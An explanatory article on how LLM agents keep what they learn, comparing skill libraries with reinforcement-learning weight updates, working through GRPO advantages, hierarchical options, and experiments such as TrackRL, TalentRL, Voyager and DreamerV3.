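# Skill libraries and end-to-end reinforcement learning for LLM agents

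## Two places to keep what an agent learns

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text. An LLM agent is a program that shows the model a situation, carries out the action the model writes in response, and shows it the result. Such agents search the web, operate office software and write code. By default they start each task without anything they learned from earlier ones, so an agent that has worked out how to log in to a music service has to work it out again the next time.

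The two main places to keep what an agent learns are a skill library and the model's weights. A skill library is a stored collection of reusable procedures, a few of which the agent gets with each new task. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, and developers can change them by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Training is end-to-end when the score covers the whole task and the agent keeps no separate skills. A person can correct or delete individual entries in a library, which nobody can do to a lesson in the weights, but a lesson in the weights takes up no room in the prompt. Many systems of 2025 and 2026 use both, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for their results.

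### One lesson, stored twice

ALFWorld, a text game used in much of this research, gives an agent household tasks such as finding an apple, heating it and putting it in the fridge. The agent receives an observation, a sentence or two about what is in view, and answers with an action such as "go to countertop 2". This repeats until the task ends or the agent runs out of steps. One attempt from start to finish is a rollout, and the record of it is a trajectory. In the apple task, the reward at the end is 1 if the hot apple is in the fridge and 0 if not. *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a similar run, in which the agent needed eight steps to find an egg, heat it in the microwave and set it on a countertop.

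The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. Slightly simplified, Xia and colleagues write it as

π_θ(a | o, d, c)

which is the probability of action a, given the observations so far (o), the task description (d) and whatever else stands in the prompt (c). The subscript θ stands for the weights. A skill library changes c and leaves θ alone; reinforcement learning changes θ.

Now let the agent fail in a typical way: it finds the apple and puts it in the fridge cold. A text skill against this failure has a name, a principle and a condition. The one in the library of Xia and colleagues bears the name "Use State-Changing Tools Early". Its principle is to pick up the object and go straight to the nearest appliance that can heat, cool or clean it, before putting it down anywhere. It applies when the agent has just picked up something whose temperature or cleanliness must change.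 The same lesson could also take the form of a short function (an invented one, for illustration):

```python
def heat_and_store(item, target):
    """Use when the task asks for a heated item in a given place."""
    go_to(find(item))
    take(item)
    go_to("microwave 1")
    heat(item, "microwave 1")
    go_to(target)
    put(item, target)
```

The function is exact and runs the whole sequence in one call, but it breaks in a kitchen that has a stove and no microwave. The text version leaves the choice of appliance to the model, which may choose badly or ignore the advice. A real example of a code skill is `spotify_login`, which takes an email address, looks up the user's stored password and logs in. It comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), whose agent works in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that a program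 can operate. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) compares such functions to options, the skills of older hierarchical reinforcement learning, which each have a start condition, an inner policy and a stopping rule.

Reinforcement learning stores what an agent learns in the model's weights rather than as text. After training, an agent that is holding a cold apple and has been told to heat it is more likely to walk to the microwave and less likely to open the fridge. The same weight changes may also improve or worsen how it handles plates and lamps, and there is no separate entry for the lesson that a person could delete.

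### The cycle of a library

A working library goes through a cycle: write, verify, store, retrieve, use, revise.

Xia and colleagues have a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, write the skills from both successful and failed trajectories. From each failure, o3 extracts where the attempt went wrong and what the agent should have done there. Wang and colleagues' agent writes its own skills during a task. It defines a function, calls it immediately and rewrites it if the call fails.

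Code is easier to verify than text because it can be run. Voyager, a Minecraft agent covered in the robot-learning survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), keeps a growing library of verified code skills. Wang and colleagues save a function once it runs without an error, which is a weak test because a function that fetches the wrong playlist would also pass. The only way to test a text skill is to see whether agents do better with it. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into training. Its system, TrackRL, has the agent attempt the same task several times and randomly chooses which attempts include each retrieved skill. The difference in success rate between attempts with and without the skill estimates its contribution, regardless of the task's difficulty. TrackRL removed one skill that lowered the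 success rate by an estimated 11 percentage points. The estimates for well-tested skills clustered near zero, so not every skill in a library can be assumed to help.

Storing a skill means filing it under a description of when it applies. Xia and colleagues' library grows from 55 skills to 100 during training. Zhu and colleagues reject any candidate that closely resembles a skill already in the library or one they have discarded as harmful. When a new task arrives, a retriever compares the task's description with the stored ones and copies the best matches into the prompt. It usually does this by turning the descriptions into lists of numbers and measuring how close they are. Xia and colleagues' agent always gets the general skills, plus up to six for the current type of task.

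Agents often fail to use the skills in their library. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested recent models inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. When the library held ten or more skills, nearly all of the lost performance came from runs in which the model called no skill. Calls to the wrong skill stayed below a few percent.

Revision is the last step in the cycle. TrackRL removes harmful skills, retires those the model no longer needs and keeps the rest. The results in *Selm* (2026) suggest that this upkeep matters a good deal. Skills written by people, or by a model in one go, brought only limited improvements if left unchanged, while a system that kept updating and retiring skills did better with each of three models. However, the comparison is between whole methods, so it cannot separate the effect of revising skills from the effect of retrieving them well.

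### How GRPO changes the weights

Most of the training experiments on skill libraries use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in their work on mathematical reasoning. The idea is to judge each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the agent ought to have done. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the model itself, and GRPO does without it by taking the group's own scores as the baseline. Each rollout gets an advantage:

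A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Let the agent try the apple task eight times, the group size that Xia and colleagues use, and succeed three times. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each success gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failure gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. Three times 1.29 and five times 0.77 balance, as they must. (Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the standard deviation, and then the values are +1.21 and −0.72; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

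Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving a lone success in eight +2.65, but each of four successes in eight only +1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as extra weight for groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. That seems useful on a hard task, where the agent needs to learn from the rare success. Wang and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.625 and −0.375 in the apple example.

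The update then raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of one) in successful rollouts and lowers it in failed ones, in proportion to the advantage. Clipping limits this change using the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the agent produced the rollout. Once the ratio passes a bound (say, 1.2 for a success or 0.8 for a failure), moving it further in the same direction brings no more benefit, which keeps a single lucky batch from changing the model too much. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so if the agent opened three empty drawers before putting a hot apple in the fridge, the update makes opening drawers more likely too. Only the comparison over many rollouts corrects this.

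When all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group gives the update no direction. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

A skill library might help during training even if the agent can later do without it. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B model succeeded on 6.9 percent of heating tasks. If all heating tasks were equally hard, eight attempts at a task would all fail 56 percent of the time, so more than half of the groups of eight would provide no training signal. If a hint in the prompt lifted the success rate to 20 percent, that share would fall to 17 percent. But Xia and colleagues expect little from giving skills to an unprepared model, and they begin with cold-start fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate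 a teacher's worked examples.

### Three comparisons

Claims that "skills help" or that "training beats skills" can rest on quite different experiments.

Some studies compare the two places directly, testing a frozen model (one whose weights don't change) with a skill library against a trained model without one. Wang and colleagues report both results for Qwen2.5-32B. The model completed 30.7 percent of AppWorld's normal test tasks with a library and no training, and 69.2 percent with GRPO training and no library. This gap was measured for one model and one way of prompting it, and a stronger model may make better use of written skills.

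Other experiments train one copy of a model with a library and another without, to test whether the library improves the training. The weights change in both copies.

One can also test the same trained model with and without its library. Because the training is identical, the difference in performance measures how much the trained agent still depends on having the skills in its prompt, but not whether training with them helped.

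Zhu and colleagues report the results needed for both of the last two comparisons. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ALFWorld with plain GRPO, with their own TrackRL, and with Xia and colleagues' SkillRL. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the skills. The table gives success rates in percent on the "seen" split of the test tasks.

| Starting point | Training | Tested with skills | Tested without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
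| Model as released | None | – | 19.3 |
| Model as released | GRPO | – | 58.6 |
| Model as released | SkillRL | 62.1 | 42.1 |
| Model as released | TrackRL | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| After cold-start fine-tuning | GRPO | – | 93.6 |
| After cold-start fine-tuning | SkillRL | 91.4 | 85.0 |
| After cold-start fine-tuning | TrackRL | 98.4 | 96.1 |

Starting from the released model, TrackRL with its library beats GRPO by 19.5 points. When testers withhold the skills, 14.1 points of that lead remain, so that part comes from the weights. The other 5.4 points depend on having the skills in the prompt.

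In the SkillRL row, the trained model scores 20 points higher at test time with its library than without it. With the library it beats plain GRPO by only 3.5 points, and without it, it scores 16.5 points below. Ordinary training would have put much of what the library supplies into the weights. This is weak evidence about SkillRL, because a rival team ran it on a smaller model than its designers used and, in this row, without the cold-start stage they consider critical. When Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the skills, the score fell to 11.7 percent, below that of the untrained model. But the row does show that removing a library can greatly lower a model's score even when training with it gained little over plain GRPO.

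### What a fair test holds equal

With cold-start fine-tuning, plain GRPO, which has no library, rises from 58.6 to 93.6 percent in the table, and TrackRL's lead over it shrinks from 19.5 points to 4.8. The two arms of a test therefore need the same starting checkpoint (the same saved weights) as well as the same base model. If only the arm with the library gets the cold start, the experimenter will credit the library with the effect of the teacher's examples. The original SkillRL result is open to this objection because its ALFWorld arm learned from 7,500 teacher-written examples before reinforcement learning began, while the GRPO score beside it comes from another group's paper. The design does not support Xia and colleagues' claim that the whole 12.3-point gap is due to their skills.

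Teacher data can also come in through the skill library. When training starts from the released model, TrackRL leads GRPO by 19.5 points if GPT-5.6-Luna writes the skills, but by only 10.2 if Gemini-2.5-Flash does. In the GRPO arm, no outside model reads the agent's failures. Some of TrackRL's lead may therefore come from a second model's advice, which a developer could have supplied in other ways, such as through training examples.

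Runs with and without a library should also get the same number of rollouts. Wang and colleagues used 384 per training step with the library and 288 without. Retrieval needs equal care, because an experiment can make it easier than it will be in use. In their main test, dataset labels limited the agent to skills from closely related tasks, and it completed 72.0 percent of tasks. When it searched the library with a standard retrieval model, it completed 66.3 percent, less than GRPO without a library. It still beat GRPO on a stricter measure, the share of scenarios in which the agent solves all three related tasks, by 56.0 percent to 51.8.

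Even the test tasks can differ. TrackRL's percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 128, whereas GRPO's scores by task type add up to 140 tasks. This mismatch probably matters little when the lead is 19.5 points, but it matters more for small gaps. The 5.4 points that TrackRL's library adds at test time amount to seven tasks, and agents vary from run to run. Zhang shows how single runs can mislead. If an agent solves each task half the time, with or without its library, and is run once independently under each condition, it will succeed without the library and fail with it on a quarter of the tasks, as though the skills had done harm. He also warns against comparing attempts in which an agent fetched a skill with those in which it did not, since the agent chose when to fetch one and may have done so on the harder tasks.

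### Reward, cost and interpretability

Besides success, researchers measure how many steps and tokens an agent uses. The two counts can move in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues tried several reward schemes for training with a library. With a bonus for making and using skills, the agent took 12.1 steps and generated 1,475 tokens per task. With a bonus for completing both tasks of a pair, it took 15.7 steps but generated only 1,361 tokens. A function call replaces several steps, but the agent first has to spend tokens writing the function. Step counts can also make code skills look more efficient than they are, because a call to `heat_and_store` performs six commands but can be counted as one step. Zhang recommends reporting what happens inside such calls.

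A library also uses budget that the agent could have spent on something else. Zhang cites experiments by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from adding skills or memory to a web agent often vanished once the plain agent could take 15 steps instead of 10. This doesn't invalidate the original gains. A developer may want to know whether to switch on a library, overhead included, or how best to spend a fixed budget, and these are different questions. Preparation also takes time. On eight H100 processors, Xia and colleagues spent about three and a half hours collecting trajectories and distilling skills from them, two hours on cold-start fine-tuning and 24 hours on reinforcement learning.

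Interpretability here means how well a person can tell from an agent's readable parts what it will do and why. A library of plain sentences is easy to read, but the sentences don't necessarily drive the agent's behaviour. Zhang distinguishes between the skills an agent can see, those a retriever ranks highly, those the agent loads and those it follows. An agent may load a skill and ignore it, and a list of skill names in the prompt can change what an agent does even if it never opens any of those skills.

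Training makes this harder to interpret, because a lesson can move from the library into the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues follow one skill that TrackRL retired at training step 39. By then, the estimated success rate without the skill had risen from a neutral starting value of 0.5 to 0.97, and showing the skill to the model made no difference. The model kept solving those tasks after the skill was removed from the library.

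## What hierarchy contributed in reinforcement learning

Researchers gave reinforcement learning agents stored skills long before language models could write them. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper policy picks a skill, which selects actions until it finishes. The agents were small and operated in grids or controlled simulated robots, so experimenters could switch off one part of the system at a time, which is much harder with an LLM agent. In several of these experiments, researchers traced the benefit of skills to something an agent can have without them.

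### Options

Most of this work describes skills as options. An option has three parts, in the definition of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*:

- a start set I, the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- an inner policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs;
- a stopping rule β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

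An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its inner policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and the option ends when the door is open. The function `heat_and_store` from the apple example has roughly this form, with its description as the start set. A text skill does not have this form, because the model reads the advice and still chooses every action. Sutton and colleagues also count a single action as an option that lasts one step, so the same algorithm can choose among actions and longer options.

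The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,o) of the reward it can expect if it starts option o in state s and chooses well afterwards. Each time an option ends, the agent replaces the old estimate with a corrected one:

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[R + γ^k max Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o)]

k is the number of steps the option took, and s′ is the state where it ended. The maximum runs over the options o′ the agent could start next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less with every step of delay, and R is the reward collected while the option ran, discounted in the same way. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence.

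Suppose an option walks four steps to a doorway and collects no reward. Let γ be 0.95, α be 1/8 and the best estimate at the doorway be 0.8. The new evidence is 0.95⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.65, so an estimate that began at 0 rises to about 0.08. This single update carries the doorway's value back four steps, whereas an update for a single action would carry it back only one.

### Fewer choices, longer routes

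If an agent has four actions and the goal is twelve steps away, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, sequences to search. If it instead has four options that each last about four steps, three choices cover the same distance, and there are 4³, or 64, sequences.

However, options can lead the agent along a worse route. For example, single actions might reach the goal in 10 steps, while options that go from doorway to doorway need 14. With γ = 0.95 and a final reward of 1, the short route is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the long one 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. More training won't help, because no combination of the options produces the shorter route.

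Both effects appear in a grid of four rooms that Sutton and colleagues used, where each room had two options, one leading to each of its doorways. When the goal was in a doorway, planning with options alone found the best policy after two passes over the grid, while two passes with single actions assigned values only to cells within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent that learned with options alone reached it sooner at first but did worse than the others in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking between doorways. An agent with both options and single actions still did better than one with single actions alone, but by less than when the goal was in a doorway.

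Keeping the single actions makes the best route available again, but the agent now has eight alternatives at every decision. If only one sequence of ten single actions gives that route, random choice finds it with probability (1/8)¹⁰ instead of (1/4)¹⁰, which is 1,024 times less likely. The agent may find the 14-step route first and improve on it, but to find a shorter one it still has to try single actions along the way, which is the search the options were meant to avoid.

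Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) quantify this trade-off in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*. They measure how hard it is to learn from experience by multiplying the number of available actions by the average length of the shortest solution. With four actions and a twelve-step solution, the difficulty is 48. Adding four options that shorten the solution to three choices lowers it to 24 (8 × 3), while adding four that are useless for this goal raises it to 96 (8 × 12).

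Their measure of exploration depends on the chance that random choices reach the goal. If only one sequence of twelve actions works, that chance is 1 in 16.8 million. Adding options that make a three-option solution possible raises it to at least 1 in 512. These options halve the difficulty of learning but make a first success about 33,000 times as likely. This fits Li and colleagues' theoretical result that skills help more with exploration than with learning from experience the agent already has.

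Skills also help more when the solutions to different problems have more in common, because a skill that shortens only one solution still adds a choice to every decision. Fixed action sequences that ignore the current state can even make both measures worse. The proofs cover only deterministic environments whose sole reward is at the goal. In tests on small grids and puzzles, including a 2×2 Rubik's cube, the two measures together were good predictors of how much experience four learning algorithms needed.

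### Correct options that slowed learning

Even options that work perfectly can slow learning. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent in a similar four-room grid four options from the first episode. Each option took the agent by the best path to one doorway from anywhere else in the grid. The agent learned more slowly than one with no options. Every doorway was at least five steps from the goal, so trying an option at random took the agent away from the goal and undid its progress. The same options sped up learning if the agent received them only after 20 episodes, or if it couldn't use them in the room with the goal.

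Sutton and colleagues had found that options helped even in the first episode. The two set-ups differ in goal position, randomness of movement and where options could start, and neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered. The start condition alone could turn the same four skills from harmful to helpful, which is useful to know when building a skill library.

Jong and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier evidence for options. Many systems that discovered their own options learned the inner policies through experience replay, which stores past steps and applies the update to them again, but researchers compared these systems with an agent that used no replay. Jong and colleagues ran three agents that were identical for 20 episodes. After that, one carried on as before, one used replay to build options for reaching the doorways, and one used replay to improve its estimates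 for the whole task. Both agents that used replay improved markedly over the first. Without the replay-only agent, an experimenter would have credited the options with the whole gain. An unequal cold start can similarly make a skill library look better than it is.

Some agents start with high value estimates for everything they haven't tried, so they keep trying new things until the estimates fall. For these agents, options made no difference to learning speed, even when one led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to try each single action often enough to rule it out. Removing actions worked better. An agent learned very quickly when it could use only options until it reached the goal's room and only single actions inside it, because it had far fewer situations to explore. However, the designers had to know which room held the goal. An agent that had to find the room itself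 would have done much of the exploring by the time it got there.

### Separating exploration from training

By 2019, hierarchical agents were solving simulated robot tasks on which flat agents, those without a hierarchy, made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested four explanations:

| | Training | Exploration |
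|---|---|---|
| Longer actions | H1: the upper policy sees shorter episodes, so reward travels back faster | H2: the agent keeps to one course for several steps and covers more ground |
| More meaningful actions | H3: the value of moving to a place is easier to learn than the value of a joint torque | H4: trying random destinations is more useful than trying random torques |

The tasks used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". In AntMaze it walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor, and in AntPush it must push a block aside to reach its target. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze it pushes a small block to a target location. In HIRO, the best hierarchical method, an upper policy sets a new goal position every ten steps, and a lower policy moves the joints and receives a reward for getting close to that position. Each result is an average over five runs of up to ten million steps.

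In HIRO, the ten-step interval sets both how long the agent pursues one position while gathering experience and how many steps each training example for the upper policy spans. Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. In training, the benefit came mainly from using an interval longer than one step, especially in AntMaze and AntPush. Longer intervals during exploration tended to help on every task except AntMaze. But even when the upper policy set a new position at every step, the agent often made progress on tasks where flat agents had made hardly any, so longer actions could not explain the whole gap between hierarchical and flat agents.

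They next trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It chose joint torques directly, but 30 percent of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70 percent from its own. If meaningful actions made learning itself easier (H3), the shadow agent should have fallen behind. But it came close to the hierarchical agent on all four tasks, with a slight drop in AntMaze, provided that it used multi-step rewards. With these, it learned from the sum of several steps' rewards, with three steps working best, plus its own estimate of the rewards that would follow. It also needed the hierarchical agent's experience, since a flat agent that used multi-step rewards with its own exploration still made almost no progress.

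The last experiment removed that help. Explore & Exploit trains two flat agents, one to earn the task reward and one to reach randomly drawn positions. At regular intervals it picks one at random to act, with an 80 percent chance of choosing the reward-seeking agent. Switching Ensemble trains five flat agents on the task reward and picks one at random for each interval. Both methods use multi-step rewards, and neither has an upper policy that learns which agent should act. They roughly matched the hierarchical agents, except for Explore & Exploit on AntBlockMaze and Switching Ensemble on AntPush. Intervals longer than one step almost always worked better.

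Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helped mostly through exploration (H2 and H4). Longer actions helped training only through multi-step rewards, and more meaningful actions had a negligible effect on it. The result is persuasive for these tasks because flat agents reproduced most of the benefit. However, each of the flat methods used several policies, and performance fell when those policies shared one network, so some modularity remained useful. Explore & Exploit also sampled its goals as positions in space, a representation the designers chose because it suits navigation. All four tasks used the same robot, and agents trained on one task at a time, so the experiments could not show whether a skill learned on one task helps with the next.

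### Reuse and the cost of finding skills

*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), lists five benefits of hierarchy: reuse across tasks, exploration, credit assignment (working out which decisions led to the result), planning and interpretability. Hierarchy helps planning because a model that predicts the outcome of a whole skill needs fewer predictions to look equally far ahead, so errors have less chance to build up. It helps interpretability because a person can follow "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" far more easily than a list of joint forces. Klissarov and colleagues add that only some hierarchical methods produce skills with such clear meanings.

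They also warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly. The extra effort is justified if the agent will use its skills on many later tasks, or if it can get them with little computation or experience from existing knowledge, such as a language model. LLM skill libraries may have both advantages. A strong model can write a plausible skill after reading a few trajectories, and the agent can retrieve it for thousands of tasks. But a skill that works in the usual case may still fail in an unusual one. In the survey's example, a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors meets a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

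The exploration benefit may carry over less well to LLM agents. The ant began with random joint movements, while a pretrained language model already proposes mostly sensible actions. The model still gets stuck when every attempt at a task fails, but it starts much closer to success than an agent that wanders through a grid.

### Two hierarchies in language-model training

A conversation has two natural levels, messages and the tokens within them. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an early method for LLM agents, trains the two levels differently. A critic estimates the value of each whole message, or utterance, and the policy chooses the tokens within the message and learns from the critic's estimate. If an agent writes ten messages of fifty tokens and is scored for success only at the end, the critic has to carry credit back across ten messages instead of 500 tokens. This is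 the hope behind H1. GRPO, by contrast, would credit all 500 tokens equally. ArCHer's hierarchy stores no skills, so it gives a person nothing to read or edit.

*TalentRL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) puts the hierarchy into the skill library by grouping skills under "talents", short descriptions of a general strategy. For a question about the birthplace of the author whose novel inspired *Blade Runner*, the model picks the talent for questions with an intermediate step, whose guidance is to identify the author first and then search for the birthplace. The choice also affects retrieval. The system finds the 20 skills most similar to the task, adds a bonus to the scores of those that belong to the chosen talent, and puts the top five in the prompt. A talent is a looser form of hierarchy than an option because the model chooses it only once, at the start, and it has no stopping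 rule and does not select actions.

If the agent fails, it may have chosen the wrong talent, or it may have chosen well and then searched badly. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues compare one attempt with three control attempts at the same task. Two controls keep the talent, but one gets no skills and the other gets only the top two. The third has neither the talent's guidance nor its retrieval bonus. They average the differences in reward between the main attempt and the controls, then double and cap the result to get the advantage for the tokens that chose the talent. For example, if the main attempt and the control with two skills succeed with a reward of 1 and the other two controls fail with 0, the differences are 0, 1 and 1, and the advantage is 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33. The tokens that carry out the task get an ordinary GRPO advantage.

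This signal is noisy. If an agent succeeds half the time whatever its prompt contains, at least one of the three controls will differ from the main attempt in seven cases out of eight, and the model will receive credit or blame for a choice that made no difference. Over many tasks these errors should cancel out. A more lasting problem is that none of the controls tries a different talent. Two of the three keep the same talent, so they measure whether the skills helped rather than whether the model chose the right strategy.

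Chen and colleagues tested TalentRL on seven question-answering benchmarks with three models. They compared it with five other methods that combine reinforcement learning with a skill library, including SkillRL and Wang and colleagues' SAGE. All six methods began with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, but TalentRL's fine-tuning also used additional examples with talents. The table gives average success rates in percent.

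| Model | Start, other methods | Start, TalentRL | Best other method after training | TalentRL after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 | 34.7 | 41.9 (SkillRL) | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.3 | 42.8 (SkillRL) | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 34.5 | 43.1 (SAGE) | 43.8 |

TalentRL finishes first with every model, but its lead shrinks during reinforcement learning, from between 1.3 and 3.7 points to between 0.7 and 1.2 points. The extra examples could therefore account for the whole final lead. The smaller lead doesn't prove that the routing signal is useless, because a weaker starting model has more room to improve. With Llama, the lead also depends on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but counts as much as each of the larger benchmarks. On the average of the other six benchmarks, SAGE leads by 0.4 points with Llama.

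On ALFWorld, TalentRL solved 139 of 140 household tasks, or 99.3 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for Skill1 and 89.9 percent for SkillRL. The Skill1 and SkillRL scores come from those methods' own papers, which used different training data and test conditions. TalentRL's model was first fine-tuned on successful runs by GPT-5.5, which brought it to 90.7 percent, already above SkillRL's published result. Further fine-tuning with talents raised it to 93.6 percent, a gain of four tasks, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 99.3 percent. No agent in the comparison went from plain fine-tuning to reinforcement learning without talents, so it is unknown how much the hierarchy contributed to the last step. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, TalentRL completed 79.6 percent of purchases, fewer than the 82.9 percent reported in Skill1's paper.

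The talents do make one of the agent's decisions readable. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions need several linked facts, the trained model chose the "find the intermediate person or thing first" strategy in 89 percent of cases. On WebShop, the talents are closer to product categories. The model assigned 322 of the 500 shopping goals to the clothing talent, and all 322 did ask for clothes. On ALFWorld, it never used two of its five talents. Because the agent solved nearly every ALFWorld task, Chen and colleagues caution that these choices show a preference and are not evidence that a different talent would have failed.

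## Code skills, learned skills and single policies in Minecraft and Craftax

In Minecraft, a player digs up blocks in a randomly generated world and crafts them into tools. The tools form a progression called the tech tree. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, mining iron requires a stone one, and mining diamonds requires an iron one. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. In 2023, two very different agents reached diamonds. Voyager used a frozen model and a library of code skills, while DreamerV3 used reinforcement learning without a library. SCALAR, a 2026 system for a simpler game called Craftax, combines the two approaches. Its library holds readable descriptions of skills, and a trained network carries out each skill.

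### How Voyager builds its library

In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing programs. The model was frozen, so the agent could keep what it learned only in its library of executable skills and its record of past tasks. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Voyager with introducing this kind of growing skill library.

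Each cycle starts with a curriculum, a prompt used to get a new task from GPT-4 that isn't too hard. The prompt lists the bot's inventory, surroundings and health, along with the tasks it has completed and failed. In a desert, a sensible choice might be to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. The prompt excludes building and placing tasks because Voyager receives no images and can't check whether they succeeded.

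GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task, and Voyager runs it in the game. If the function fails, the next prompt includes the error and any messages from the game. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and after the error message it rewrote the function to craft a wooden axe. GPT-4 gets up to four rounds before the curriculum moves on.

A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete, mostly from the inventory. For example, it accepts rotten flesh as evidence that the bot has killed a zombie. It makes mistakes, such as sometimes failing to accept string as evidence that the bot has killed a spider.

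If the function passes, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it. The library stores the function under the description's embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. For each new task, GPT-3.5 suggests how to solve it, and Voyager retrieves the five functions whose descriptions best match the suggestion and the latest feedback from the game. In a test of 309 retrievals, the right skill was among the five 96.5 percent of the time.

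GPT-4 can call the retrieved functions in its new code, so skills build on one another. One stored function crafts wooden planks. In simplified form, with two invented helper names standing in for several lines, it looks like this:

```javascript
async function craftWoodenPlanks(bot) {
  const log = findLogInInventory(bot);
  if (!log) {
    await mineWoodLog(bot);        // calls another skill
  }
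  const planks = plankTypeFor(log);
  await craftItem(bot, planks, 1); // calls a function written by people
}
```

The function has a bug. If the bot has no logs, `mineWoodLog` fetches one, but `log` still holds the empty result from the first line, so the function tries to craft planks of an undefined type and fails. If the bot was already carrying logs when GPT-4 first tested the function, the self-check could not have caught this. Any later skill that calls `craftWoodenPlanks` inherits the bug.

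### What the library added

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations (rounds in which GPT-4 writes or repairs code), 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the strongest of the three other agents compared. Voyager also made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster, in 6 iterations instead of AutoGPT's 92. Almost none of that speed came from Voyager's skill library, because Voyager needed only 7 iterations to make the same tool without it. AutoGPT lacked Voyager's curriculum and self-check as well as its library.

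The table shows the average number of iterations Voyager needed with and without the library. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran each condition three times, and brackets mark cases where some runs failed. For the last four tasks, they put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory. In the first column, the agent also had the library it had already built.

| Task | With library | Without library |
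|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1 of 3 runs) | – (0 of 3) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (2 of 3) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| New world: compass | 18 | 26 |

During the first exploration, the library made little difference to the early tools. Results for iron varied a lot between runs, and the advantage for diamonds rests on a single success. Without the library, however, the agent tended to stop finding new items in the later stages, where reuse should help most. Other parts of the system mattered more for exploration. Removing the self-check reduced the number of items found by 73 percent, and replacing the curriculum with a random order of tasks reduced it by 93 percent.

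The results in the new world are better evidence that the library helps. The library saved between 6 and 17 iterations on every task there, not counting the work of building it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues also gave the library to AutoGPT, whose successes on the four new-world tasks rose from 0 to 4 out of 12 runs, so the skills were of some use to an agent that hadn't written them. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of the 12 runs without any library, so the library could not make up for AutoGPT's other weaknesses.

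### Diamonds without a skill library

DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), starts with no knowledge of Minecraft and trains three networks at the same time. A world model predicts what will happen after each action, a critic estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor chooses the actions. The actor practises on sequences of about 15 steps predicted by the world model, so the agent can learn from far more attempts than it makes in the game.

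The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel image, along with its inventory, health, hunger and breath. In each episode, it earns one point the first time it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. An episode ends after 30 minutes of play or when the agent dies.

All ten DreamerV3 agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. Agents trained with three other reinforcement learning algorithms found none. Training each DreamerV3 agent took about nine days on one graphics processor. But even at the end of training, only 0.4 percent of episodes produced a diamond.

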